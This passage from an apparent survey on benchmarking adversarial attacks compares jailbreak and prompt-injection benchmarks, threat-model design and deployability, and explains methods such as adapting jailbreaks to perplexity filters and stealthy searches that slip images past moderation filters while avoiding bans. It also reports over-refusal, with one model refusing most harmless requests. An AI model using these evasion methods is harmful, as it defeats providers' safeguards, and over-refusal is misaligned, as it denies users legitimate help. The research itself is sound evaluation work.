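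Debenedetti and colleagues fixed AgentDojo's settings, tasks and checks but left the attacks open, because existing prompt injections were mostly generic and it is easy to build a defence that stops one particular attack. Researchers can add an attack by writing a short program that takes the attacker's goal and returns the text to plant. The team's own first attack used one general-purpose message for all goals. It succeeded in less than 25% of cases against the best-performing agents, and in 8% when the agent had a detector for planted instructions. These rates apply only to that message, so an attack success rate from AgentDojo means little without the name of the attack.

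Keeping the attacks separate has helped the benchmark last. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tests 13 models from six providers in the same four settings.

### Ranking current models

Several organisations now run standard attacks on current models so that buyers and regulators can compare them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, ranks models by what a reliable jailbreak would cost the attacker, and Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* uses private test items. The jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons and the Safety Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis differ in what they count as a good score.

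MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* introduced version 0.5 of a draft standard that measures the resilience gap, which is how far a model's safety score falls when hazardous requests are combined with jailbreaks. Testers first send the model the requests in plain form, using 1,200 requests across twelve kinds of hazard for text models. They then apply a standard set of jailbreaks, including role-play, misdirection and encoded text. The same evaluator scores both rounds.

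The average fall was 19.81 percentage points among 39 text models, 35 of which received a lower safety grade under attack. It was 25.27 points among five models that also accept images.

Using the same evaluator for plain and attacked requests helps to isolate the effect of the attacks. But the gap between the two scores is a poor basis for ranking models. Suppose one model gives safe replies to 95% of plain requests and 75% of attacked ones, and another falls from 70% to 60%. The second model has half the gap but gives more harmful replies to both kinds of request, so a buyer needs the score under attack as well as the gap.

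The grades also depend partly on the choice of reference system. MLCommons calls a system "Good" if it gives between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violating responses as the reference. The draft results don't name the models, so readers can use them to see how common the weakness is but not to choose a product.

Version 0.7, from February 2026, changed how the benchmark chooses attacks. This version came without scores, and MLCommons (2026) said it was not a benchmark release. In *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) object that many benchmarks give no principled reason for including one attack and leaving out another. Well-known jailbreak styles then dominate those benchmarks, and a model can score well by resisting those styles.

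Their remedy is to classify attacks by how the prompt manipulates the model. Each prompt belongs to exactly one category, and testers sample across the categories and report results for each. This matters when a benchmark is updated. Suppose attacks of one type succeed 10% of the time and attacks of another type 50%. If an update changes the set from 80% of the first type to an even split, the ASR rises from 18% to 30%. The model would seem to have become much weaker, although only the mixture had changed. Separate results would show that the success rate for each type had stayed the same.

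The 0.7 method covers attacks made in a single message, but not longer conversations or prompt injection through outside material. A report on version 1.0, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, has followed.

The other, newer design is the Safety Index, launched for 56 models in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026). It combines four public evaluations with AA-Safety-Adversarial, Artificial Analysis' own test of whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. Artificial Analysis plans to add more sophisticated techniques in later versions. Because the index combines all five results, a model could do well overall and still be weak under attack, so someone interested in robustness would want the AA-Safety-Adversarial result on its own.

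Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, and runs open-weight models locally without separate safety filters. The aim is to imitate what a motivated person could do, which seems a reasonable threat model, since anyone who downloads a model can leave out the filters. But the index therefore compares open models without filters to closed models that may have extra protection. It is a poor guide for a company that plans to run an open model behind its own filters.

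### Counting harmless requests

The benchmarks differ greatly in how they handle models that refuse too much. MLCommons measures the resilience gap only on hazardous requests, so a model that refused everything would have a gap of zero.

JailbreakBench uses its 100 harmless requests to check separately for excessive refusal. Llama 2 refused more than 60% of them even without an added defence, which makes its 0% ASR under two of the four attacks less impressive. Vicuna, another open model, refused 9%. Chao and colleagues flag a new model or defence only if it refuses more than 90%, so the check catches only extreme cases. AgentDojo's test is stricter because an agent that refuses to work fails its user's tasks, and those failures show up in the first two figures.

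Only the Safety Index combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless requests it answers into one score, using a weighted mean that favours refusals. The choice of weight can decide a ranking. Suppose model A refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 90% and answers 95%. In a simple weighted average that counts refusals twice as much as answers, B leads by 91.7 to 86.0. If refusals count four times as much as answers, A leads by 91.2 to 91.0.

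Artificial Analysis favours refusals because the first version of its benchmark covers only requests that have no legitimate use and involve harms almost everyone condemns, in areas such as child safety and weapons of mass destruction. It leaves out subjects where the right answer is a matter of judgement, such as bias and manipulation, which makes scoring easier but excludes many of the hardest decisions about refusal.

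### Which attacks have no benchmark?

Each benchmark tests only some kinds of attack. To find out what they miss together, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, collected attacks from 932 studies and sorted them into 507 types. They placed the types in a matrix with four rows for the attacker's target and six columns for the technique. The columns correspond to the defence that the attack gets around:

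- **Instructional** attacks upset the order of priority among the model's instructions.
- **Persuasion** uses deception or social pressure to overcome safety training.
- **Obfuscation** disguises text so that filters miss it.
- **Cross-modal** attacks use images, sound or video.
- **Indirect injection** is another name for prompt injection.
- **Model internals** attacks exploit or alter the model's inner workings.

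They then marked the cells that HarmBench (H), AgentDojo (A) and InjecAgent (I) test. InjecAgent is an earlier prompt-injection benchmark with 1,054 cases. The numbers below are attack types, and an asterisk marks partial coverage.

| Target | Instructional | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Cross-modal | Indirect injection | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful output | 78 H* | 108 H | 125 H | 53 H* | 0 | 13 |
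| Control of tools | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 A, I | 0 |
| Private information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 A, I | 13 |
| Disruption of service | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

HarmBench, AgentDojo and InjecAgent cover at most six of the 24 cells. Adding JailbreakBench and two other jailbreak collections fills no new cells. HarmBench shares no cells with the other two main benchmarks, but AgentDojo and InjecAgent cover the same two cells, contrary to Iyer and colleagues' claim that the three have no cells in common.

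One of those cells, private information by indirect injection, contains no attack types, although AgentDojo includes goals such as leaking a user's emails. Such attacks evidently fall in other cells. The boundaries between cells are hard to draw in general. When a second AI model reclassified 200 attacks, it chose the original cell for 80.5% of them.

The matrix reveals whole classes of attack that have no standard test, most clearly in its bottom row. Iyer and colleagues cite one published attack that made reasoning models produce up to 46 times as many tokens as normal, and another that cut a service to 1% of its capacity with five requests a minute. A benchmark that scores only the replies would miss both, since the answers may be correct and harmless. Testing for these attacks would require recording the tokens, time and money each request uses, and setting an attacker budget, such as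 a number of queries per minute.

The percentage is much less informative than the empty row because it depends on how coverage is counted. Leaving out partial coverage lowers it from 25% to 17%. Counting attack types instead of cells raises it to about 80%, or 55% without partial coverage, because the covered cells are the ones researchers have studied most. Iyer and colleagues reject the count by attack type because the amount of research on a threat doesn't show how important it is. Their objection is fair, but counting cells doesn't measure importance any better. It gives the one known way of disrupting a service through obfuscation the same weight as 125 ways of obtaining harmful output.

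The matrix can't be used on its own to estimate risk, because it doesn't show how often attackers try each kind of attack, how often they succeed or how much damage results. Some attacks on model internals, for instance, need access to the weights, so they threaten a downloaded model but not a customer service chatbot that outsiders can only message. A cell may also count as covered even though its test is weak. AgentDojo counts as covering indirect injection whether the tester uses one generic message or a search fitted to the defence.

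### The designs side by side

A dash in the table below means the benchmark sets no common rule. The three 2024 benchmarks leave the attacker budget open, while the two newer ones limit the attacker's effort only indirectly, through their choice of attacks.

| Benchmark | Threat model | Attacker budget | Attacks | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | User seeking forbidden help; white-box or black-box, depending on the attack | — | 18 methods in the first comparison | Language model trained for the task; a matching program for copyrighted text |
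| JailbreakBench | User seeking forbidden help; each submission declares its access | — | — | Llama 3 with written instructions |
| AgentDojo | Outsider who controls marked text in material that the agent reads | — | — | Program that checks the state of the simulated setting |
| MLCommons, versions 0.5 and 0.7 | User with access to prompts only | One message per attempt | Standard set of known jailbreaks, chosen by category from version 0.7 | Same evaluator with and without attack |
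| Safety Index | Motivated user of a developer's service, or of an open model without filters | Implied by the chosen techniques | Common techniques chosen by Artificial Analysis | Counts refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones |

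## What must a threat model state?

An attack success rate (ASR) describes one attacker working under one set of rules against one system. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats it as an estimate of the probability that, under stated conditions, an attack achieves a goal drawn from a stated range. Two ASRs are comparable only if the probabilities they estimate are comparable. The paper gives the analogy of a drug trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. Such a trial can't show which treatment is better, however many patients take part.

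A published comparison reported success rates of 89% for a new jailbreak attack and 31% for the gradient search GCG, but it did not give the two attacks the same number of attempts. The new attack drew 392 replies for each request and kept the most promising one, whereas GCG drew a single reply.

Besides the number of attempts, a threat model for a language model should state six things:

- **Goal:** what the attacker wants, and which requests or actions represent it in the test
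- **Knowledge:** whether the attacker knows what defence is in place and how it works
- **Access:** what the attacker can see or change in the model
- **Control:** which parts of the model's input the attacker can write
- **Limits:** what the attacker's text may look like
- **System:** whether the target is a bare model or a model with a system prompt, filters and other protection

Even the attacker's goal needs checking. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests about political activities from a large jailbreak study, all supposed to break AI companies' usage rules. Only one clearly broke OpenAI's rules, while seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed, so a high ASR in this category is weak evidence about safety.

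Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, a convention known as Kerckhoffs's principle. Nasr and colleagues follow it so that the result reflects the strength of the defence rather than the attacker's ignorance.

### Grades of access

Nasr and colleagues distinguish white-box access from two levels of black-box access. At one level, the attacker sees output scores, which give the model's probability for each possible next token. At the other, the attacker sees only the text of the reply.

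Output scores help an attacker because they show whether a failed attempt came close. If a change of wording raises the probability of an agreeable first word from 0.1% to 2%, the model will probably still refuse, but the attacker knows to keep the change. An attacker who sees only the text would get two refusals and learn much less.

Some attackers can also fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples), using either downloaded weights or a provider's fine-tuning service. Rando and colleagues note that allowing fine-tuning would be pointless for image classifiers, since the attacker could simply train the classifier to be wrong. It makes sense for language models because someone who wants forbidden information doesn't mind if the model gets worse at everything else.

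An attack can combine grades of access, for example by using gradients on an open model to prepare a prompt for a closed one. The threat model should therefore state what access the attacker has to the target and, separately, which other models the attacker may use.

### The input and the system

A chat service uses a fixed template to join separate messages from the operator, the user and the model into one text. An outside attacker usually controls only some of the messages and can't change how the service joins them. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which describes a software toolbox for jailbreak research, shows how easily testers can accidentally give the attacker more control than this.

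Attacks like GCG search over tokens directly and can end up with sequences that no typed text would produce. For instance, a search might put the token "un" before the token "able", while a service would turn the typed word "unable" into a single token. An attack that depends on such a sequence is useless against a service that accepts only text. Earlier tools looked for these sequences only within the attacker's part of the prompt. *AdversariaLLM* reports a check of the whole conversation, on 750,000 candidate prompts from 3,000 GCG runs. The check caught 2% more impossible sequences than the earlier tools, and these affected 94% of the runs.

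A threat model must describe the system under test just as exactly. Suppose a jailbreak works on 40% of requests against a bare model, and an output filter catches 90% of the harmful replies. The same attack then has an ASR of 40% against the model and 4% against the product. The system prompt also affects results. *AdversariaLLM* warns that a model trained for robustness under one system prompt may look robust but overcautious with that prompt, and less robust and less overcautious with another.

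A threat model must also state the settings for generating replies. Chouldechova and colleagues varied the temperature, which controls how random the replies are, on two Llama 2 models. The success rate of a single attempt stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the chance of at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, likewise conclude that an attack success rate needs to be reported with the target's configuration, the attack's settings and the method of judging.

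### Two papers and a system prompt

Suppose two papers each propose a jailbreak and test it on the same model, with the same 100 requests, number of attempts and judge. The operator's system prompt tells the model to refuse dangerous requests. In paper A, the attacker can rewrite that prompt, and the attack succeeds on 80 requests. In paper B, the attacker can only type a user message, and the attack succeeds on 50.

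A reader who sees only 80% and 50% will think that A's attack is much stronger. Now suppose that someone runs both attacks under both rules:

| | Attacker may edit the system prompt | Attacker writes only the user message |
|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 80% (published) | 35% |
| Attack B | 90% | 50% (published) |

B's attack is stronger under either rule. The 30-point lead for A came entirely from the permission to edit the system prompt.

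A threat model can realistically either allow or forbid the attacker to edit the system prompt. A company that builds a product on someone else's model writes the system prompt itself, while a customer of that product can't change it. But a paper that tests a defence has to choose between these rules carefully. If the defence is an instruction in the system prompt, an attacker who is allowed to edit the prompt can delete that instruction, and the test then doesn't measure how well it works.

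Under A's rule, the attacker may edit the system prompt but doesn't have to, so B's attack would succeed at least 50% of the time. The published figures don't give a similar lower bound for A's attack under B's rule, because that attack may depend on editing the system prompt.

### The limit that language models lost

The pixel limit keeps a picture's correct label fixed and gives every paper the same rule. Jailbreak research has no such limit, which Rando and colleagues argue has made the field's problems harder in three ways.

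Attacks on language models are hard to define because any text might count as one. A user can get harmful output by asking a model to repeat a harmful passage, but this doesn't expose an interesting weakness. Nobody has a general rule for excluding such cases.

Problems with no fixed limit on the attacker's changes are harder to solve because defenders don't know what they have to defend against. With a fixed limit on pixel changes, a defender can train against strong attacks within the limit or try to prove that none can succeed. Without such a limit, defenders mostly train on known attacks or add filters. Attackers have trouble too, because no formula measures harmfulness. Automated attacks therefore optimize a stand-in, such as the probability that the reply begins by agreeing to help. Rando and colleagues say that human experts still find better attacks than these programs do.

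Finally, results are harder to evaluate, because testers depend on fallible judges and companies change closed models without notice.

Rando and colleagues consider the objection that the field has moved from toy problems to real ones. Researchers could have limited jailbreaks to a prefix of fixed length, for example, but chose to study what attackers can really do. Rando and colleagues also argue that it is still hard to establish that a chat model will never reveal harmful information, because an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions. This is their reply to the objection that jailbreaks ought to be easier to prevent because a chat model should never explain how to build a bomb, whereas a classifier must label some pictures "guacamole" and not others.

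The argument about measurement seems stronger than the one about difficulty. Image robustness is far from solved even with a fixed limit, but the limit let everyone see how slow progress was. The argument is also weaker for prompt injection than for jailbreaks. In AgentDojo, for example, the attacker can write only in certain places and a program checks the result.

### Simpler problems

In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) think that current tests mix up what a model's developer wants it to refuse with whether an attacker can overcome the refusal. HarmBench, for example, counts reproducing copyrighted text as a failure, but some developers never trained their models to avoid it. Those models would do badly even without an attack.

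Some researchers want academics to work on narrower problems, one at a time. A benchmark could test only whether an attacker can make a model use slurs, which a program can detect far more reliably than harm in general. Or researchers could train a model to withhold a key unless it receives a secret input, and measure how well different attacks find an input that releases the key.

The hidden key would restore a check that is available for image attacks. An attacker who can change an image without limit can always succeed, so if an unlimited attack fails, the test must be faulty. Jailbreak attacks have no such limit and often fail anyway, so failure may mean either that the model is robust or that the attack is weak. With a hidden key, the testers know that a successful input exists, so they can conclude that an attack is weak if it finds nothing.

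Schwinn and colleagues also favour open models and shared leaderboards. Attack prompts prepared on open models in 2023 also worked on closed models until the providers updated those models. Outsiders still can't tell whether the closed models became more robust or a filter now blocks the known prompts. For closed models, Schwinn and colleagues suggest giving researchers access to versions that stay fixed for a guaranteed period.

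Later work addresses parts of this programme. *AdversariaLLM* provides common implementations of twelve attacks and thirteen judging methods. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) introduces ReliableBench, a set of harmful requests on which automated judges are more consistent. The paper excludes closed models, partly because they change and partly because providers often suspended accounts that submitted harmful queries.

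Testing open models on their own makes a benchmark less realistic, as Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge. Real products have filters and monitor their users, and a benchmark without these may miss how the parts interact. People, not automated attacks, discovered that putting a harmful request in the past tense was enough to jailbreak most leading models. A contest to find hidden keys would probably not have revealed this. Open models may also lag behind closed ones, so academics could be studying weaknesses that companies have already fixed.

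Rando and colleagues also recommend well-defined problems for scientific work, but they think a security attack on a vaguely defined problem is worth publishing if the potential harm is clear, even if nobody can measure it precisely. Such attacks are realistic but much harder to compare. They can prove that a weakness exists, but they can't show whether next year's model is 10% or 50% safer. The hidden key looks like the better test for comparing search algorithms, though it would be close to useless for deciding whether to release a chatbot.

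### A limit based on likely text

*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) proposes a counterpart to the pixel limit for language models. The attacker's prompt must look reasonably like ordinary text, and the attacker can't change the system prompt or the chat template, or write the start of the reply.

The score depends on how often pairs of neighbouring tokens occur in a collection of one trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and other text. The probability P of a token is the number of times it follows the previous token in the collection, divided by the number of times the previous token occurs. The researchers add one to the count of each pair so that an unseen pair doesn't get a probability of zero. They then slide a window of eight tokens along the prompt. Each window contains seven pairs, and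 its perplexity is

(1/P₁ × 1/P₂ × … × 1/P₇)^(1/7)

High perplexity means the text is unusual. An attack may not use a prompt whose perplexity exceeds 38,276 in any window, a threshold that allows 99.9% of ordinary text.

Because the formula averages over seven pairs, a window can contain some bizarre pairs and still pass. Suppose an ordinary pair has a probability of 1 in 100 and a bizarre one 1 in a billion. A window with two bizarre pairs has a perplexity of 10,000 and passes. With three, the perplexity is 100,000 and the prompt is rejected.

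This rule excludes the gibberish strings that GCG adds to a request and the usual output of PRS, a random search that was the strongest attack in the study. Without changes, both attacks' success rates fell to almost zero. Boreiko and colleagues then adapted all five attacks, mainly by making them discard any candidate that failed the filter. The table gives averages over ten models.

| Attack | No filter | Adapted to the filter |
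|---|---|---|
| PRS, random search | 89% | 82% |
| GCG, gradient search | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN, genetic search | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR, rewriting by a second model | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST, search for a fluent ending | 10% | 10% |

The order didn't change. If the researchers had applied the filter without adapting the attacks, the three lowest-ranked attacks, which already aim for fluent text, would have ranked highest. PRS and GCG would have looked like attacks that any lightweight filter could stop. The ranking therefore depended less on the limit than on whether the attacker knew about it.

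A stricter threshold has more effect. When Boreiko and colleagues lowered it so that only 95% of ordinary text passed, PRS had difficulty exceeding a 25% success rate on the smaller Llama 2 model. But a service with that threshold would reject a good deal of ordinary text.

Unlike perplexity computed by a language model, the score is the same for every target, needs only a table of counts, and lets anyone see which pairs made a prompt look odd. Testing with it also takes less computation. In a trial with 50 requests, a filter based on Llama 2's own perplexity left PRS with the same success rate, 62%, but the attack needed about 4.5 times as much computation. Boreiko and colleagues warn that such a filter could look more secure merely because researchers ran out of computing time.

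Unlikely text may not be a fair proxy for an implausible attacker. Boreiko and colleagues translated 300 harmful requests into other languages, with no attack added, and counted how many the filter rejected. It rejected 0.3% in English, 29% in German, 37.7% in French and 68.7% in Finnish, but none in Chinese or Korean. They consider the rates for most of the grammatically simpler languages relatively low. Still, when a filter rejects two thirds of plain Finnish requests as unrealistic, its results depend as much on the text collection behind it as on how plausible the attacker is.

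Gibberish is also easy to send, since anyone can paste a published string that works into a chat window. The adapted PRS attack produces text that passes the filter, but only after a long search by someone who knows how to run it. Some providers may well have a perplexity filter, since the chip maker NVIDIA recommends the measure. A perplexity limit describes such a system well, but it gives little information about who would attack it.

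The parallel with images is also incomplete. The pixel limit follows from the task, but fluent wording doesn't change how harmful a reply is. Boreiko and colleagues have restored a useful common rule for comparing attacks, but it is a convention that researchers would have to agree on.

### Nineteen attacks under one threat model

A threat model can instead fix the attacker's access and control without restricting the text they write. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested 19 attacks and 15 defences this way. Their attacker is a user who sends a single message, sees only the reply and can't edit the system prompt. They chose this restricted attacker because an attack that works under these conditions will also work for someone with more access.

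Some of the attacks originally needed more access than this. GCG needs gradients, so Luo and Han prepared its prompts on open models and sent the finished text to the targets. They also gave attacks of the same type the same number of queries, but that number ranged from 5 to 80 across types. Plain requests with no attack succeeded 22.67% of the time with 5 queries and 36.83% with 80, so the number of queries alone affects the success rate. The results can therefore rank attacks within a type but not across types.

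Luo and Han also departed from the common threat model by preparing some of the GCG prompts on Vicuna and Llama 2, which were among the targets. This in effect gave the attack white-box access to those two models. To keep to the stated rule, they would have had to prepare the prompts on models outside the test.

Their best-protected system, with defences before and after the model and a safety reminder in the prompt, cut the ASR by 97.4% on average. But Luo and Han chose the attacks for their success against undefended models, and did not adapt them to the defences. They acknowledge this, and explain that choosing attacks to suit particular defences could look like cherry-picking. The figure applies to an attacker who doesn't know which defences are in place, and the perplexity filter showed how much that knowledge can matter.

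Luo and Han left out the most advanced closed models, partly because the attacks almost never worked on them in trial runs and partly because providers may apply stricter filters to accounts with repeated violations. Two testers who send the same prompt to the same model could then face different filters.

Filling in the six fields for both studies shows how far apart two careful threat models can be:

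| Field | Boreiko and colleagues | Luo and Han |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Help with 300 harmful requests from HarmBench | Help with 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench |
| Knowledge | Attacker knows the filter and adapts to it | Attacks not adapted to the defences |
| Access | White-box allowed, though only GCG needs it | Text only; prompts may come from attacks on open models |
| Control | One user message | One user message |
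| Limits | Perplexity below 38,276 in every window | None on the text |
| System | Llama 2's safety system prompt and a perplexity filter | No safety system prompt on the Llama models; defences added singly and in combination |

Both studies tested the attack that Boreiko and colleagues call PRS on the smaller Llama 2 model and used HarmBench's judge. Boreiko and colleagues report a success rate of 82% without the perplexity filter. Luo and Han report 2%, although their version of the model had no safety system prompt and should have been easier to attack. The most likely reason is that Boreiko and colleagues ran a new search against the model for each request, while Luo and Han reused one ready-made prompt. On Llama 3.1, the two studies report similar rates, 97% and 100%, so no fixed correction could convert one study's figures into the other's.

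## Which attacks could a real attacker carry out?

A threat model can be complete and still describe nobody who exists. A benchmark meant to measure security needs deployable attacks, which a stated real attacker could carry out against the system as it is served. To qualify, an attack has to pass four tests:

- **Access:** the attacker can see and change everything the attack requires.
- **Survival:** the altered input still works after whatever happens to it on the way to the model, such as photography, compression or parsing.
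- **Purpose:** the altered input still does what the attacker wanted it for.
- **Persistence:** detection, rate limits and account bans don't stop the attacker before the attack succeeds.

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) sets similar conditions for objects such as computer programs. The attacker must have a way to make the changes, and the altered program must still function, look plausible to an analyst and survive preprocessing.

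The table applies the four tests to four attacks.

| | Altered photo | Sticker on a traffic sign | Altered loan application | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Can upload pictures and see which ones the service removes | Can reach the sign, but not the car's model | Usually sees one decision | Can send messages and read replies |
| Survival | Rounding, resizing, compression | Distance, angle, light, many video frames | Checks that the entries are possible and agree | The service's chat template and filters |
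| Purpose | Viewers can still see the forbidden content | The car misses the sign | The applicant still gets a useful loan | The reply gives real help |
| Persistence | Removed pictures count towards a ban | Someone may notice the sticker | Staff may ask for documents | The provider may suspend the account |

### Altered photos

Suppose someone alters the pixels of a forbidden picture to get it past a photo service's filter. The attacker can't access the filter's gradients, but can upload altered copies and see which ones it accepts. Decision-based attacks use only these decisions. The original one needed more than 100,000 queries to find a small change reliably, and later ones need between a tenth and a thousandth as many.

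Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that the total number of queries is the wrong measure. A harmless upload costs the attacker almost nothing, but a picture that the filter flags may count towards a ban. They write the attacker's cost as

cost = Q × c + F × p

where Q is the number of queries, c is the basic cost of each, F is the number of flagged queries and p is the extra cost of being flagged. When they ran five existing attacks on an ImageNet classifier, treating the picture's original class as the forbidden one, between 50% and 84% of the queries were flagged.

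These attacks get so many queries flagged because they use binary search to find the boundary between accepted and flagged pictures. Suppose 1,000 small steps separate an accepted picture from the forbidden one. A binary search tests the midpoint, discards half the range and repeats, so it needs about ten queries, of which the filter flags around five. The attacker could instead start from the accepted picture and move towards the forbidden one a step at a time. That might take hundreds of queries, but the filter would flag only the last.

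Debenedetti and colleagues added this idea to the RayS attack and tested both versions on a commercial filter for sexual content, using 200 pictures. To get half the pictures past the filter with changes of at most 32/255, the original attack needed 225 queries per picture, of which 172 were flagged. The stealthier version needed 311, of which 79 were flagged. Meta restricts an account for a day after seven violations. Under a similar rule, the stealthier version would use up about 12 accounts per picture, compared with 25 for the original. These account figures are estimates, since the commercial filter didn't penalise flagged pictures.

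The filter also accepted only ordinary pictures with 256 brightness levels, but the attack normally searches in finer steps than that. The researchers had to make the steps coarser, and they think this is why the filter was harder to fool than research models. The final changes were four times the leaderboard's usual limit and were noticeable, but the pictures still showed what the attacker wanted to post.

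Stealth can also cost an attacker more than it saves. From the published rules of social media sites, Debenedetti and colleagues estimate that a flagged query costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one. Their stealthy version of another attack, HopSkipJump, cut the flagged queries from 953 to about 610 but raised the total from 1,752 to more than 1.1 million. With these counts, the stealthy version saves money only if a flagged query costs more than about 3,300 times as much as an ordinary one. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) criticizes stealthy attacks in general for the same reason and proposes attacks that take both costs into account. Debenedetti and colleagues recommend that benchmarks report both flagged and total queries, which lets readers apply their own prices.

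An altered picture that fools a model may no longer fool it after the service compresses the file. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) tested this with four black-box attacks that use the model's confidence scores. Each attack altered pictures of cats so that a classifier would label them as dogs. The researchers compressed the results as JPEG files, trained a detector to recognise altered pictures, and asked 127 people to rate how visible the changes were.

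| Attack | Survived compression | Detector score (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | Ratings of "not altered" or "slightly visible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECLIPSE | 18.67% | 0.50 | 62.55% |
| Square Attack | 15.33% | 0.96 | 8.94% |
| SimBA | 2.00% | 0.63 | 27.23% |
| SimBA-DCT | 1.33% | 0.73 | 82.34% |

ECLIPSE, the researchers' own attack, blurs its changes, which seems to make them harder for compression to erase. A picture counted as surviving compression if the model's confidence in "dog" dropped by less than 0.05. The paper's conclusion reports an 89% success rate for ECLIPSE, but that is the share of pictures for which confidence dropped by less than 0.3. The attack stops as soon as confidence passes 0.5, so some of those pictures probably no longer fooled the model after compression.

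ECLIPSE also needed a median of 8,125 queries per picture, which would be a serious problem for an attacker on a service that bans accounts. None of the four attacks did well on every measure.

The researchers ran the attacks on uncompressed pictures and compressed only the finished results, so the low survival rates don't show that compression is a good defence. If a service compresses every upload before filtering it, the responses to the attacker's queries already reflect the compression, and the attack can adjust to it.

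### Stickers on traffic signs

Anyone can put a sticker on a road sign, but car makers keep their recognition models secret. An attacker therefore has to design the sticker using a public model and hope it also works on the car. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested three published attacks of this kind on four recent cars, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the US.

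Researchers used two public models to prepare stickers for stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. Not every car they tested recognises both signs, which left 30 combinations of attack, public model, car and sign. They ran each combination three times. In 28 combinations, the car recognised the sign every time. The other two both hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests on research models.

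One possible reason is that cars can keep a detected sign in memory. Wang and colleagues showed a sign to each parked car for one to three seconds, hid it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded to the sign. A sticker meant to hide a sign from such a car has to work whenever the car could detect it, while a fake sign has to fool the car only once.

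If a car remembers a sign once it has detected it, an attack must hide the sign every time, so the average success rate per detection is misleading. Suppose a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign, and a sticker defeats each with a probability of 90%. The average success rate is 90%, but the chance of hiding the sign all ten times is 0.9^10, or about 35%. When Wang and colleagues accounted for memory, the success rates of some attacks fell from about 50% to 90% down to 6.6% or less, even with white-box access.

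But memory can't be the whole explanation, because the car that the stickers fooled has this kind of memory, and the one car without it resisted all six attacks. The tests also took place at 5 mph on a sunny, empty rooftop car park, and three runs can easily miss an attack that works one time in ten. The 6.67% shows that success on research models poorly predicts success on cars, but it doesn't estimate the risk on the road. An attack that reliably hides stop signs from one popular car is still a serious finding.

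In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, working mostly at Microsoft Research, examined systems with millions of users. Attackers faced another obstacle there, because objects made to fool a vision model did so in only some frames of a video. The researchers suggest treating such inconsistency as a possible sign of an attack.

A vandal could also knock over a stop sign. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that this takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. A car has to cope with missing signs anyway, so a benchmark of the whole car should include them.

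### Loan applications, web pages and malware

Many models take a table of entries as input instead of a picture, and an attacker can't set those entries freely. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) checks four kinds of rule. Some entries can't change at all, some have to stay within bounds, and some have to be of the right type, such as a whole number. Entries may also have to agree with one another, as a loan's monthly payment must with its size, length and interest rate. An attack that produces a record breaking any of these rules counts as a failure.

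With rules like these, a weak attack can make a model look very robust. One network correctly classified 68.3% of the loan applications that it should have rejected, and two older gradient attacks didn't lower that figure. The researchers' new gradient attack, CAPGD, adjusts its step size and, after each step, repairs any records that break the rules. It reduced the figure to 0.2%. When they added a slower search that needs no gradients, the figure fell to zero.

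Even CAPGD can fail on a network that isn't robust. On internet traffic records, which must satisfy 360 rules, it had no effect on any of five networks. The slower search cut the accuracy of one of them from 96.1% to zero, so the gradient attack had failed there because of the rules.

An attack that follows the rules may still not be deployable. CAPGD needs the model's gradients and the slower search needs its output scores, but a loan applicant normally sees only the bank's decision. An attack can also follow the rules while changing an entry that the applicant couldn't get documents to support.

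The most convincing way to check that an attack is possible is to build the object it describes. Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025) did this in *CaFA* with phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. A detector may read a page as a list of measurements, and an attack can easily produce an impossible list, such as one where all the links are empty but 20% lead to other sites. Judged by one set of rules learned from data, only 3.3% of the lists from an ordinary PGD attack were possible, compared with 77.7% from a version designed for tables, which changes few entries and keeps each one to its proper type. Neither attack had access to the rules.

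They then took 11 real phishing pages and tried to rebuild each one by hand to match the altered measurements. With the best versions of their attack, six of the 11 pages could be rebuilt and got past the detector. Making the attack follow a newer set of learned rules didn't help, because those rules missed subtle relations between kinds of link. Eleven pages is a small sample, but trying to rebuild them gives better evidence of deployability than producing thousands of altered sets of measurements without trying to build the pages.

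*Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022), a case study of Windows malware, allows gradient attacks on a program's measured features as long as the attacker can build a program with the resulting features.

### Jailbreaks through a public interface

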